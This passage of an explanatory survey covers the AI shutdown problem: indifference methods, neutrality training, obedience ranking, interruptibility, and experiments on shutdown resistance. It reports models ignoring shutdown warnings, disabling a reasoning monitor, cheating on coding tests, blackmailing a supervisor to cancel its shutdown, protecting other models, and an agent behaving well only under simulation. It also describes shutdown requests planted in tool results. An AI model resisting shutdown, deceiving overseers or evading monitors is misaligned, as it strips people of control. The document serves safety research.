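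Rivalry isn't necessary for this. Agrawal and colleagues also study agents that share a payoff but may have different beliefs about it. For a single agent whose belief is a bell curve with mean μ and standard deviation σ, and a human who follows the Boltzmann model, they show that the agent defers if

|μ| ≤ βσ² / 2.

With the standard example's mean of 4 and standard deviation of 12, the owner's β must be at least 0.056. If the value of two agents' actions is the sum of their separate values, agents that defer alone also defer together. Two robots clearing unrelated rooms would meet this condition.

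A small departure from the sum rule can change the result. Suppose β and σ are both 1 and an agent expects its action to be worth 0.4. When alone, it defers because 0.4 is below the limit of 0.5. If both agents acting brings a bonus of 0.15, its action is worth 0.55 whenever the other agent acts, so it stops deferring if it expects the other agent to act. The sum rule therefore offers little security for agents whose work overlaps.

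*On Corrigibility and Alignment in Multi Agent Games* considers two agents that aren't sure whether their interests conflict. For some beliefs, an agent becomes more willing to act under supervision as the human becomes less rational. The paper also models a network defender that can ask a human for advice about an attacker. In that model, the results for a perfectly rational human and for one who chooses at random match those for a single robot.

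## Objectives that make the agent neutral about shutdown

A choice-informed robot leaves its switch alone because it would learn something from a press. That reason can fail if its owner makes mistakes, its model of her is wrong, or it has nothing left to learn. Some researchers have instead tried to design a robot that gains nothing by avoiding shutdown, whatever a press might mean. Such a robot could be badly wrong about its owner's values and still let her switch it off.

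Soares and colleagues reject simply penalising a robot for tampering with its switch, because the robot would still benefit from preventing the switch from being pressed and so would look for ways to do it that the penalty doesn't cover. They compare the penalty to adding a refrigerating element to a toaster that burns bread.

### Paying the robot to shut down

The fixed-reward robot expects 4 from clearing the room and 0 from being off. With a 20% chance that someone presses the off-switch, deferring is worth 3.2 and disabling the switch is worth 4. Suppose the designer adds a reward for shutting down after a press. If that reward is 3, deferring is worth 0.8 × 4 + 0.2 × 3 = 3.8, so the robot still disables the switch. If the reward is 5, deferring is worth 4.2, but a guaranteed press is worth 5, so the robot tries to get someone to press the switch.

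Soares and colleagues prove that this happens generally. The robot will sacrifice some of its task to prevent a press if the payment is low enough, or to cause one if it is high enough. A robot that can't reach its own button might even deliberately cause harm so that people press it.

Carey tries a very large reward for shutting down in the game where an agent may have a faulty reward function and can detour around its shutdown button. With a reward of 100, a faulty agent goes to the button and shuts down, which prevents the disaster. But a working agent does the same, so the human gets nothing from either. *Shutdown-seeking AI* defends this kind of goal partly as a tripwire, because an AI that learned to escape human control would shut itself down and harm nobody.

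A compensating reward of exactly 4 makes deferring and bypassing equally good, but only while the robot expects 4 from clearing the room. If the robot notices that the top of the pile is junk mail and raises its estimate to 8, the compensating reward is too low again. It therefore has to change with the robot's expectations.

### Utility indifference

In *Utility indifference*, Armstrong (2010) proposed adding a compensating term to an AI's utility function to make it neutral about shutdown. Armstrong imagines a person ready to use a detonator to destroy an AI at the first sign of betrayal. An AI that valued its survival would first take control of the detonator. If it valued its own destruction as highly as whatever it would otherwise have achieved, it would have no reason to do so. The designer needs to be able to edit the AI's utility function, but doesn't need to understand it.

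Soares and colleagues apply the idea to a shutdown button. They give the agent a normal reward for its task and a shutdown reward that applies after a press. For each plan, they then add a correction to the shutdown reward:

correction = expected normal reward if nobody presses − expected shutdown reward if somebody does.

Suppose the household robot's shutdown reward is 1 for shutting down after a press and 0 for carrying on. The robot expects to score 4 if nobody presses, so the correction is 4 − 1 = 3. If somebody presses and the robot shuts down, it scores 1 + 3 = 4, the same as it expects without a press. If it ignores the press, it scores only 0 + 3 = 3, so it obeys.

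Soares and colleagues prove that an agent with this objective obeys a press of the off-switch and won't give up any normal reward to make a press more or less likely. This holds whether the owner or a child presses it, and even if the robot's reward counts love letters as rubbish. But until somebody presses it, the robot behaves exactly as if it were certain that nobody would, which causes two problems.

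The agent can raise its score by arranging for the button to be pressed after bad news. In Soares and colleagues' example, a coin toss is worth 10 to the agent if it lands heads and nothing if it lands tails, so the toss is worth 5 on average. If the agent builds a small arm that presses the button on tails, the toss is worth 10. The button now goes unpressed only when the coin lands heads, and the correction gives the agent the same 10 when the button is pressed.

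The household robot could clear the room and attach a device that presses its switch if the papers turn out to have mattered. Its owner would lose her papers just as often, but the robot's score would rise from 4 to 10. The robot would even prefer an action with a 1% chance of +12 and a 99% chance of −1,000, as long as the device pressed the switch after every loss. Armstrong recommends using an event whose probability stays constant, such as a quantum measurement, but the probability that an owner presses the switch can change.

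The robot also has no reason to build helpers that obey the switch. Suppose it can build a machine to carry boxes, and making the machine respond to the switch would reduce the robot's reward by 0.01. The designer could subtract 1,000 from the shutdown reward if the machine keeps running after a press, but the correction would add the 1,000 back. The robot therefore builds a machine that ignores the switch, to avoid losing the 0.01. Soares and colleagues prove that it would do so no matter how large the penalty or how small the gain.

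Carey and Everitt analyse causal indifference, a repair that Taylor proposed in 2016. The robot imagines that something outside its control has set the instruction. For each plan, it works out its normal reward if the instruction is "carry on" and its shutdown reward if the instruction is "shut down", then chooses the plan with the highest total of the two. A machine that ignores the switch now loses the robot 1,000 in the shutdown case. The arm gains the robot nothing, because fixing the instruction doesn't change how the coin lands.

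Causal indifference still gives the robot no reason to keep its owner informed. It might shut a door to keep dust out of the hall without considering that this stops her from seeing what it is doing. To prove that the robot remains under her control, Carey and Everitt assume that a robot that doesn't care which instruction she gives will leave her able to give the right one. That assumption seems reasonable for a household robot, but much less so for an agent whose work affects what people know.

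### A gain of 0.01

Carey's last two games use a simple form of indifference, in which the agent's reward for shutting down equals what it would expect from carrying on once it has reached the button. The two games differ only in the value of the detour:

| Effect of the detour on the agent's reward | What a faulty agent does | Result for the human |
|---|---|---|
| −0.01 | Goes to the button and obeys a shutdown order | She can average +0.9 |
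| +0.01 | Takes the detour | She loses 50 in 5% of games and can't come out ahead |

Carey thinks a small gain from disabling the shutdown button is as realistic as a small cost, since an agent might find another use for the button's materials or computing power. For example, a household robot that is indifferent to shutdown would take the battery out of its off-switch if that let it vacuum for slightly longer.

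A designer could try to keep the agent exactly indifferent by adjusting for every such gain, but then the agent's objective would no longer determine what it does. Letting the human break ties doesn't help, because the agent is indifferent between shutting down and its best alternative whenever shutdown is available, so it would leave all these decisions to her. Carey doesn't find a satisfactory solution.

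Indifference still makes the problem much smaller. When a press is almost certain, deterring a fixed-reward robot that expects 100 from staying on takes a tampering penalty of nearly 100. For an indifferent robot, any penalty larger than the incidental gain from tampering is enough, however likely a press is. The designer still has to foresee the ways the robot might tamper with the switch.

### Preferences between trajectories of the same length

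Thornley distinguishes two ways to lack a preference. If an agent is indifferent between two options, any small improvement to one of them makes the agent prefer it. If the agent has a preferential gap between them, it may still lack a preference after a small improvement to one. For example, if someone can't decide between two careers, raising the pay of one by a euro per year probably won't settle the choice.

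Thornley's proposed solution uses such gaps. The agent should have preferences between trajectories (everything that happens until it shuts down) of the same length, but none between trajectories of different lengths. The household robot would then prefer clearing two rooms in an hour to clearing one, but would have no preference between working for an hour and working for a day.

Indifference wouldn't be enough. Suppose the robot were indifferent between shutting down now and clearing either one room or two in an hour. It would then have to be indifferent between clearing one room and clearing two, so it would be useless.

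*Towards Shutdownable Agents* (Cullen, Garland and colleagues, 2026) defines preferences by behaviour. An agent prefers an option if it reliably chooses it, and lacks a preference if it chooses at random. For cases where the agent can't be sure when it will shut down, the paper uses a condition called Neutrality+, which Thornley derived from same-length preferences and some further assumptions. Under this condition, if two plans have the same possible lengths, the agent adds up each plan's expected reward at every length and picks the plan with the higher total, ignoring how likely each length is.

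Suppose the household robot can pay 0.01 to tamper with its switch, which lowers the chance of an early shutdown from 20% to 1%:

| Plan | Reward if it shuts down early | Average reward if it finishes | Ordinary expected reward | Total under Neutrality+ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leave the switch alone | 0 | 4 | 3.2 | 4 |
| Tamper with it | −0.01 | 3.99 | 3.95 | 3.98 |

Unlike a fixed-reward robot, a robot that satisfies Neutrality+ leaves the switch alone, because it acts as if it had no influence over when it shuts down. But if tampering brought a gain of 0.01 at both lengths, the total would be 4.02 and this robot would tamper too, so Carey's objection also applies here. A preferential gap stops the robot from preferring a longer trajectory, but the robot will still accept a gain available at every length.

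In *Corrigibility Transformation*, Hudson (2026) objects that an agent like this treats a tiny chance of surviving a shutdown command as if it were guaranteed. Suppose the robot has an hour left before it shuts down. Tidying up is worth 1 whether or not it survives, while preparing for the next day's work is worth 5 only if it survives. Even if its chance of surviving is one in a million, the robot adds each option's value if it is shut down to its value if it survives. This gives 1 + 1 = 2 for tidying and 0 + 5 = 5 for preparing, so it prepares.

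### Training agents to be neutral

Cullen and colleagues trained agents to have these preferences in small gridworlds, where an agent collects coins and can press a button that delays its shutdown. The agent plays the same gridworld 32 times without remembering how long its earlier runs lasted. Their reward function, Discounted Reward for Same-Length Trajectories (DReST), gives it this reward for a coin:

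λ^(*a* − (*i* − 1)/*k*) × *c*/*m*

Here *c* is the value of the coin, and *m* is the most the agent could have collected in a run of that length. The best short run, even if it collects fewer coins, therefore earns as much as the best long run. The other factor reduces the reward for repeating a length, where λ is a number below 1, *i* is the number of the current run, *k* is the number of lengths available, and *a* is the number of earlier runs in which the agent chose the same length.

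Suppose λ is 0.9, there are two lengths, and the agent's first two runs were both long. If its third run is also long, the factor is 0.9^(2 − 1) = 0.9. If it is short, the factor is 0.9^(0 − 1) ≈ 1.11. The agent would do best to alternate, but it can't remember its earlier choices, so its best option is to choose each length with probability 0.5. Thornley and others proved in an earlier paper that an optimal agent will do this and also collect as many coins as possible at each length.

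Cullen and colleagues used two standard reinforcement learning algorithms, PPO and A2C, and also fine-tuned a small language model, Llama-3.2-3B, on written descriptions of similar choices. In the table, usefulness is the share of the available coins that the agent collects, given the length it chose. Neutrality is 0 if it always chooses the same length and 1 if it chooses two lengths equally often. All the scores come from situations the agents hadn't seen in training.

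| Agent | Usefulness, ordinary reward | Usefulness, DReST | Neutrality, ordinary reward | Neutrality, DReST |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 0.67 | 0.74 | 0 | 0.75 |
| A2C | 0.64 | 0.74 | 0 | 0.77 |
| Language model | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0 | 0.97 |

Cullen and colleagues were surprised that the DReST agents were more useful in gridworlds, and suggest that choosing at random helped to prevent overfitting. With PPO, the ordinary agent scored higher on the gridworlds it had trained on, with 0.95 to the DReST agent's 0.89.

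They also gave the language models 100 prompts that offered a chance to influence a human overseer's decision about when to shut them down. The model with the ordinary reward took the chance 91% of the time and the DReST model 47% of the time. This is an improvement, but a model that satisfied Neutrality+ should never take the chance. In the sample prompt, a model that leaves the overseer alone gets 21 coins if it shuts down early and 46 if it shuts down late, for a total of 67. A model that influences the overseer gets 8 or 30, for a total of 38.

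Since 47% is close to 50%, the model may simply have learned to choose at random between two options. Cullen and colleagues plan to test for Neutrality+ in later work. Tools such as *ShutdownMod* (2026), which inserts shutdown requests into recordings of agents at work, are making harder tests possible.

### The price of neutrality

Thorstad objects that this measure of usefulness hides a large loss, because it compares an agent only with others that run for the same length of time. Thorstad likens the agent to a tax dodger who decides not to pay because he will be better off with the money whether or not he goes to jail, ignoring that paying makes jail less likely. Likewise, the agent does its best at each length but ignores that it could have chosen a longer run. In a gridworld where it can extend its run from two steps to five, it does so only half the time, however many coins it could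 collect with the extra steps.

If the household robot could either work for one more hour or recharge and work for a week, it would recharge only half the time. Thorstad calls this kind of loss a "safety tax" and argues that developers should find out how much agents resist shutdown before accepting the loss.

Cullen and colleagues acknowledge that their measure differs from ordinary usefulness. They also note that the theory requires only some randomness, so a robot that recharged 95% of the time could still qualify. DReST, however, trains agents towards an even split. The tax also depends on what counts as shutdown. If running out of battery counts, a robot that satisfies Neutrality+ won't give up any reward to make that less likely. If only a button press counts, the robot can recharge normally, and the objection is much weaker.

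Another worry is that training an agent to be reliably neutral might be as hard as training it to share human values. Cullen and colleagues think neutrality should be easier to train, because developers can observe exactly how long an agent runs and so can reward it accurately.

### The corrigibility transformation

Hudson's method turns almost any goal into one that accepts shutdown and other changes. It starts by letting the agent refuse a shutdown request without losing reward, so the agent has no reason to sacrifice reward to prevent one in another way. The designer then replaces the agent's goal. The new reward for each action is the long-run reward the agent would expect under its original goal if it took that action and refused all requests. The agent gets this reward whether or not it refuses, plus a small bonus if it accepts.

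For the household robot, suppose disabling the switch costs 0.01 and the bonus is 0.1:

| Plan | Value under the original goal | Reward under the new goal |
|---|---|---|
| Clear the room, refuse shutdown | 4 | 4 |
| Clear the room, accept shutdown | 3.2 | 4.1 |
| Disable the switch, clear the room, refuse shutdown | 3.99 | 3.99 |
| Disable the switch, clear the room, accept shutdown | 3.99 | 4.09 |

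The robot therefore clears the room and accepts shutdown. It gets the reward after choosing an action but before carrying it out, and it gives no weight to later rewards, so a shutdown can't take away any reward it values. It still plans ahead, because the prediction covers the long-run results of each action.

Hudson proves that the new goal leads to the same performance as the original until somebody requests a change, as long as the original goal doesn't include preserving itself for its own sake. An extension of the method makes the agent build only helpers that also accept changes, but it assumes that the designer can identify every action that would create one that doesn't accept them.

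A gain of 0.01 from disabling the switch would defeat this method too, since disabling it would then earn 4.11. Hudson recognises this and advises designers to ensure that disrupting the switch always leaves the agent at least slightly worse off. The method also gives the agent a working way to refuse shutdown, which would be dangerous if training failed to teach it the new goal.

In Hudson's main language model experiment, three models had to write code that could pass its tests only by cheating. A monitor read their reasoning, and the models were told they would be shut down if it detected an intention to cheat. When they knew they could disable the monitor, they did so 73.4% of the time, but this fell to 1.0% when the prompt gave them the transformed version of the goal. They still cheated in 92% of cases with the transformed goal, so it made them accept oversight but didn't make them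 honest. The experiment changed only the prompt, so it doesn't show whether a model would reliably learn such a goal in training.

### Ranking obedience above the task

Nayebi's five ranked objectives each have a score and a weight, set so that a gain on the task can never compensate for disobedience. The standard example's payoffs lie between −20 and +10, and these weights meet Nayebi's conditions:

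| Objective | Score | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| Defer to the human | +1 for waiting, −1 for acting or switching itself off | 84 |
| Preserve access to the switch | 0, or down to −1 if the switch becomes less likely to work | 50 |
| Tell the truth | +1 if every message is true, −1 otherwise | 42 |
| Avoid side effects | 0, or down to −1 for changing what other goals could achieve | 41 |
| Do the task | The worth of the outcome | 1 |

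The weights are set for the case where any side effect scores the full −1, and would have to be larger if smaller penalties were possible. Bypassing the owner changes the first score from +1 to −1, which lowers the weighted total by 2 × 84 = 168. The most the robot could gain from truthfulness, side effects and the task together is 84 + 41 + 40 = 165, so it always waits.

The robot waits even for a child who likes the button, although that lowers the expected value of the task from 4 to 3.2. Nayebi points out that it also waits regardless of what it and the human know, which avoids Garber and colleagues' problem of an AI that defers less when people know more. But the robot has to ask before every action, even when its owner would much prefer it to act without asking.

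Nayebi proves that an agent can meet these corrigibility requirements and still do harm on average. If the owner approves every harmful clearance, the robot carries them all out. The proof that people benefit overall requires a human who is vigilant in Carey and Everitt's sense.

A version of the guarantee also holds for agents that learn the scores imperfectly. With the weights above, the probability of a failure is at most 5/3 × (*p* + 4*e*), where *p* is how far the agent's planning falls short of the best possible and *e* is the largest error in its learned total score. If both are 0.01, the limit is about 8%. But *e* is the largest error across all possible situations, so a single serious error in an unusual situation makes the guarantee useless, and developers might well fail to notice such an error.

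*Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* argues that obedience needs absolute priority. Suppose the owner's preference about shutdown is independent of her other preferences, so that being off always adds the same amount to the robot's utility. If clearing the room is worth 4, a robot that gets 5 for being off shuts down when it should be clearing the room, and a robot that gets 3 never shuts down. The amount must therefore depend on what the owner says, so that being off is better after "shut down" and staying on is better after "carry on".

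Any finite bonus for obeying could be too small. If obeying is worth 1,000, the robot will disobey for a job it thinks is worth 1,001. The paper therefore uses non-Archimedean utilities, in which no amount of one good can outweigh another. The robot ranks plans by obedience first and considers the task only to choose between equally obedient plans.

The paper combines this ranking with the choice-informed robot's uncertainty about what its owner wants. It also allows the human to have incomplete preferences, meaning they may be unable to rank two options, whereas in Thornley's proposal it is the agent whose preferences are incomplete.

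This ranking determines how the robot responds to an instruction. If the robot can also influence which instruction she gives, it would still have a reason to persuade her to say "carry on". It would be equally obedient either way, so it would compare the task values, which are 4 for clearing the room and 0 for being off.

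## Shutdown behaviour in trained agents

The robots in the earlier examples calculate expected values and act on them, but a trained agent may not. Its developers reward some behaviour, and the policy that training produces may not be the one that earns the most reward. Experiments can therefore test whether agents with a given objective treat their off-switches in the way that best achieves that objective. In small reinforcement learners, whether they do depends on the learning rule as well as the reward.

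### Why some learning rules ignore interruptions

*Safely Interruptible Agents* (Orseau and Armstrong, 2016) describes a warehouse robot that earns 0.6 for sorting boxes indoors and 1 for carrying boxes in from outside. It rains half the time, and if the robot is outside, someone has to shut it down and carry it in, so it earns nothing. A trip outside is therefore worth about 0.5 on average, so the robot learns to stay indoors, even though carrying boxes is the more important job.

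Orseau and Armstrong's remedy starts by making the interruption part of the agent rather than its environment. When someone presses the button, a fixed policy, such as standing still, temporarily replaces the agent's own choices. They call an agent safely interruptible if, after any number of such interruptions, it still learns to act as if nobody will ever interrupt it again.

The comparison is between two standard learning rules, Q-learning and Sarsa. Both keep a table of estimated values for every action in every situation, and after each step they update an entry using the reward received plus the estimated value of the next action. Q-learning uses the action with the highest estimated value in the new situation, whether or not the agent takes it, while Sarsa uses the action the agent actually takes.

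Suppose the household robot walks down the hall to the study each morning and earns 4 for clearing papers. On 20% of mornings someone presses the button at the study door, and the robot stands still for the rest of the day and earns 0. The two rules then value the walk to the study differently:

- Q-learning: 4, the value of the best action at the door
- Sarsa: 0.8 × 4 + 0.2 × 0 = 3.2

If disabling the button reduces the robot's reward by 0.1, doing so is worth 3.9. The Sarsa robot disables it because it estimates that leaving the button alone is worth only 3.2. The Q-learning robot puts that value at 4, so it leaves the button alone. It actually earns 3.2 per day and could earn 3.9, so it doesn't maximise its fixed reward.

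Orseau and Armstrong prove that Q-learning is safely interruptible and Sarsa isn't. Sarsa becomes safely interruptible with a small change, which is to update it using an action drawn from the agent's own policy instead of the one the interruption forced on it. They also prove a weaker result for an idealised agent that learns to act well in every deterministic environment a computer could simulate, though the agent itself is far too demanding for any computer to run. High intelligence therefore doesn't by itself make an agent resist interruption.

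The proofs require the agent to keep exploring, so pressing the off-switch early in training may have no effect. The probability that it works rises towards 1 over time. The proofs also leave open whether methods that search directly for a good policy can be made safe in this way.

Orseau and Armstrong also assume that the reward function is correct, which is a more basic limit. If the household robot's reward function counts love letters as rubbish, its owner can stop it at the study door every morning. A Q-learning robot won't resist being stopped, but it will set off for the letters again the next day because it learns nothing from the interruption.

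### The off-switch gridworld

Leike, Martic and colleagues (2017) turned the problem into a standard test in *AI Safety Gridworlds*. An agent crosses a small grid to a goal worth 50 points and loses 1 point per step. Its route passes through a cell that has a 50% chance of holding it until the episode ends, after at most 100 steps. A button elsewhere on the grid disables this mechanism. According to *Discovering Agentic Safety Specifications from 1-Bit Danger Signals* (2026), which reuses the test, the direct route takes 8 steps and the route via the button takes 12.

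The direct route therefore scores 42 if the cell lets the agent through and −100 if it doesn't, for an average of

0.5 × 42 + 0.5 × (−100) = −29.

The route past the button always scores 38. The reward favours disabling the switch by 67 points, but the designers want the opposite. They judge the agent by a hidden score that counts only uninterrupted episodes, and the direct route is better by 4 points on that score.

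Leike and colleagues trained two algorithms for a million steps each. A2C, which like Sarsa learns the value of its own current behaviour, learned to press the button, but Rainbow, a descendant of Q-learning, didn't.

Rainbow's result depended on which action the code recorded. While the cell holds the agent, the program replaces its chosen action, "left", with "up", which runs into a wall. Leike and colleagues had to make Rainbow record "up" as the action taken. If it had recorded "left", it would have learned that going left from that cell often doesn't move it, and it would have planned around the interruption like any other feature of the corridor.

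A real off-switch cuts the robot's power, which isn't an action the robot takes. If the training record includes the household robot entering an "off" state worth 0, Q-learning treats that state like any other consequence and values the walk to the study at 3.2. The robot then has the usual reason to disable the button.

### Four algorithms, one reward

Leike and colleagues attributed the difference to whether an algorithm is "on-policy", meaning that it learns the value of the policy it is following, or "off-policy". Langlois and Everitt (2021), in *How RL Agents Behave When Their Actions Are Modified*, showed that this isn't the deciding factor. They trained four algorithms on the off-switch grid and on a smaller version of another grid from the same collection, where the agent can drink whisky for a small reward, after which many of its actions are random.

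| Algorithm | What it counts as coming next | Disables the switch? | Drinks the whisky? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Q-learning | The best available action | No | Yes |
| Virtual Sarsa | An action drawn from its own policy | No | Yes |
| Empirical Sarsa | The action that actually happens | Yes | No |
| Evolution strategies | Nothing: it compares whole policies by the reward they earn | Yes | No |

Virtual Sarsa is on-policy but behaves like Q-learning, so the behaviour depends on whether the learning rule accounts for actions forced on the agent, not on whether the rule is on-policy. The whisky shows the drawback of ignoring forced actions, because an agent that can't allow for its operator's interruptions also can't allow for its own drunkenness. A designer could avoid this by recording drunkenness as a change in the environment and interruptions as changed actions, but would have to know in advance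 which disturbances the agent should ignore.

Another of their experiments added a supervisor. The agent chooses whether to do a task in simulation or in reality. Doing it honestly earns 0 in simulation and 2 in reality, and exploiting a flaw in the reward earns 1 more in either case. If the agent chooses reality, the supervisor first simulates its policy. If the simulated agent exploits the flaw, the supervisor aborts the real task and the agent receives −3.

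Q-learning and Virtual Sarsa chose reality and tried to exploit the flaw everywhere, so the supervisor stopped them each time. Empirical Sarsa learned to stay in the simulation, where nobody would stop it, and exploited the flaw there. Evolution strategies found the policy with the highest reward, which was to behave honestly in simulation and exploit the flaw in reality. Each algorithm gave the same result in all 100 of its training runs.

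The reward was identical throughout, so it alone doesn't determine how an agent responds to oversight. Langlois and Everitt suggest that the two algorithms that kept getting caught may be the best, because they make the flaw obvious to the supervisor. However, their convergence proofs cover agents that store values in a table and visit every situation again and again. Developers usually train language models with policy-gradient methods, which Leike and colleagues say aren't safely interruptible without modification. Even so, a model can learn from interruptions in this way only if they happen during its training.

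### Language models on the same grid

Çağatan and Zhao (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents*, gave text versions of the gridworlds to four language models without explaining the goal, the rewards or the symbols. On the off-switch grid, Qwen3-235B-Thinking had an average hidden score of 41.3, close to the 42 for walking straight to the goal. Its written reasoning showed that it mistook the interruption cell, marked "I", for an item to collect, although its behaviour looked like that of a model that accepts interruption. When the cell stopped it, the model concluded that the item "must have been picked up".

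GPT-5-mini averaged −17.8 and GPT-4.1-mini −45.9. With episodes limited to 50 steps, such low scores mean the models often never reached the goal. They don't indicate resistance to shutdown, because a model that pressed the button and then reached the goal would have scored 38. A test that clearly separates A2C from Rainbow can therefore be nearly useless for a language model unless someone also reads the model's reasoning.

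### Maths problems and a shutdown warning

Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues (2026) ran a more direct test, which Thorstad examines in detail. They gave thirteen language models a list of maths problems, and each model had to run a command to get the next problem. Partway through, a message warned that the next use of the command would trigger a script that shut the model down. The researchers counted a model as resisting if it still answered later problems. The three most capable models, OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5 and xAI's Grok 4, resisted 88% to 95% of the time.

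Thorstad finds this unsurprising, since the models had a task to finish and no reason to think that the shutdown served any purpose. The results with explicit instructions are more informative. When the user's prompt told the models to comply with shutdown, resistance fell to 0% for GPT-5 and 2% for o3, but only to 72% for Grok 4. When the prompt added that they should comply even if doing so interfered with the task, Grok 4's resistance was still 67%. An instruction giving shutdown priority over "literally any other instruction" reduced Grok 4's resistance to 2%.

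Schlatter and colleagues also found that models were less likely to obey the shutdown instruction when it was in the system prompt than when it was in the user's message. This is awkward for developers, who use the system prompt for standing instructions and would naturally put a general rule about shutdown there.

Researchers at Google DeepMind then tried clearer wording on three leading models. Thorstad reports that resistance disappeared when they told the models to allow the shutdown by continuing to ask for the next problem. It also disappeared when they explained that developers were shutting the model down to wipe it and replace it with a more capable one. That explanation would have given a model that was trying to survive more reason to resist, so the result is good evidence against a survival drive in this setting.

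Thorstad adds that the experiment used a single task involving no serious harm, and that the problem was largely confined to Grok 4 once the models were given explicit instructions. These points limit what the experiment shows about catastrophes, but it still supports the basic argument about incentives. The models had a goal that shutdown would interrupt, and three of them usually avoided shutdown when they weren't told to allow it. An explicit instruction works like a large penalty for disabling the switch. It is a useful safeguard if developers can state it once and rely on it everywhere, but a weaker one if they have to anticipate each way a model might avoid being stopped.

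### Shutdown requests during ordinary work

*ShutdownMod*, from October 2026, covers many more situations. It takes recordings of agents doing programming work, cuts each one off at some point, inserts a shutdown request and asks a model to respond. The model can stop, postpone, refuse, or ask for a check of the request's digital signature to see whether it came from the authorised operator. The paper tests seven models on six kinds of request at ten positions in each of 150 recordings, for a total of 63,000 evaluations.

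Most models nearly always stopped. The share of responses that didn't comply was 0.8% on SWE-bench Verified (bugs to fix in real software), 3.6% on Terminal-Bench 2 (command-line tasks), and 1.4% on SWE-chat (recorded conversations between developers and coding agents).

The test also had a version without signatures, in which the request was just text. Another version had a shutdown request hidden inside a file or database result that the agent read during its task, and the correct response was to continue the task. The table gives the results on Terminal-Bench 2.

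| Model | Didn't comply, signature check available | Didn't comply, no signature check | Stopped for a planted request |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.8 27B | 11.7% | 47.5% | 0 of 32 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 8.5% | 6.7% | 5 of 32 |
| Kimi K3 | 3.9% | 29.1% | 5 of 32 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 1.1% | 4.0% | 26 of 32 |
| Grok 4.6 | 0.4% | 7.3% | 15 of 32 |
| GPT-5.6-Sol | 0.3% | 3.7% | 12 of 32 |
| Fable 5 | 0.0% | 23.0% | 1 of 32 |

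Without signatures, a model that nearly always stops when asked is often easy for an outsider to stop. Gemini complied with 96% of the genuine requests but also stopped for 26 of the 32 planted ones. Fable 5 almost never stopped for a planted request, but it ignored nearly a quarter of the genuine ones. The household robot has the same difficulty when it can't tell its owner's press from a child's. When a signature check let Fable 5 distinguish genuine requests from planted ones, its non-compliance fell to zero. A low compliance rate may therefore reflect sensible suspicion rather than an objection to stopping.

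Doubt about the sender doesn't explain all of the non-compliance. In SWE-chat, 60.8% of the non-compliant responses came after the check had confirmed that the request was genuine. But in 18.5% of the non-compliant SWE-chat responses that the researchers classified by reason, the agent agreed to stop but chose the option to postpone, so some of the apparent refusals may be failed attempts to accept.

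*ShutdownMod* tests only whether a model stops when asked, so a model that manipulated its operator into never asking would score as fully compliant. In Schlatter and colleagues' earlier experiment, the model could interfere with the shutdown itself. The much lower rates in *ShutdownMod* therefore don't show that newer models have lost the tendency found in that experiment.

### Why models carry on

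The simplest explanation is that training rewards finished tasks, which strengthens whatever habits lead to finishing them. Several of the *ShutdownMod* results fit this. Some models gave the task's importance as their reason for continuing, in 12% of non-compliant responses on SWE-bench and about a quarter on SWE-chat. Others wrote that they had nearly finished. On SWE-bench, non-compliance rose from 0.3% near the start of a recording to 1.2% near the end. When models were told that the team had cancelled the task, they had nothing left to finish, and non-compliance was lower than for any other request in all three datasets.

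The evidence isn't uniform. On Terminal-Bench 2, non-compliance peaked around the middle of the recordings and fell to 1.9% near the end, where models less often expressed suspicion of the request, put the task first or said it was nearly finished. The reasons for non-compliance come only from what the models wrote, as classified by another model. On SWE-bench, about half of the non-compliant responses gave no reason.

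Ambiguous instructions also explain part of the behaviour. Kimi was told that it had used 95% of its token budget (its allowance of text to read and write) and must terminate immediately, and it took this as a reason to hurry and finish the fix. In the maths experiment, a model had been told to solve the problems and then received a warning from an unclear source, so it had to guess which mattered more. Both explanations can be true, since a tendency to finish tasks can affect what a model does only when its instructions are ambiguous.

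Models may also treat the situation as a game. The DeepMind researchers read Gemini 2.5 Pro's reasoning in the maths experiment and found that it often took the warning for part of a puzzle, which is understandable when the problems are very easy and the warning is dramatic. This explains the *ShutdownMod* results less convincingly. Two language models judged how likely each transcript was to come from an evaluation. They gave SWE-chat transcripts an average of 0.79, close to the 0.81 for transcripts of real use, and SWE-bench transcripts 0.95. Non-compliance was nevertheless higher on SWE-chat than on SWE-bench, so models seem to carry on even when the situation isn't obviously a test. But the judges weren't the models being tested, which may have noticed different clues.

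Some results are harder to attribute to an unfinished task. Thorstad describes an experiment in which Claude 4 could work out from fictional emails that a supervisor was about to shut it down and was having an affair. It threatened to reveal the affair unless the supervisor cancelled the shutdown. Anthropic's researchers found that most of the models they tested resorted to blackmail even when the models had no assigned goal and the replacement system would have had the same aims. The researchers suspected a mixture of self-preservation, bad reasoning and distrust of the scenario.

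Models have also acted to preserve other models. Fortune (2026) reports that researchers at the University of California suggested that models may be copying the protective behaviour in human writing, or may have a general aversion to harming other agents. If either explanation is right, a model could resist a shutdown without any reward or goal of its own at stake. These scenarios are artificial and don't show how often such motives matter in ordinary work, but they make it unlikely that one explanation covers every case.

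### Whether trained agents seek reward

If training rewards a model for finishing tasks, the model might resist shutdown because it wants the reward or because it has come to value finishing. Turner argued that the second kind of goal is more likely, since reward strengthens the computations that led to it without necessarily becoming the agent's goal.

Langlois and Everitt's results partly support this. They present their results as a correction to the assumption that reinforcement learning always produces reward-maximising behaviour, and a Q-learning agent that gets caught in every run clearly isn't maximising its reward. But evolution strategies did find the reward-maximising policy, which behaves deceptively in simulation. So it is right not to assume that training produces a reward-maximising agent, but a particular training method still might. These experiments also don't show what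 an agent is pursuing.

Çağatan and Zhao's training experiments look more like the process Turner describes. They trained small language models by reinforcement learning on four of the gridworlds, not including the off-switch grid. The visible reward rose, but the hidden safety scores didn't improve and sometimes got worse. Çağatan and Zhao attribute this to the models' initial competence, which let them quickly find strategies that earned some reward and settle on them before discovering safer ones. Training strengthened what the models were already doing. But a reward-seeking agent that explores badly could settle on the same strategies, so this evidence is only suggestive.

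The strongest reply to Turner is still Højmark and colleagues' finding that o3 became more sensitive during training to what it believed the grader rewards. The model is also one of the three that usually avoided shutdown in the maths experiment, but it doesn't follow that it did so to collect reward. Højmark and colleagues tested snapshots without safety training, and the basic result of the maths experiment fits at least three accounts: the model seeks reward, it values finishing tasks, or it follows the instruction that it takes to be the main one.

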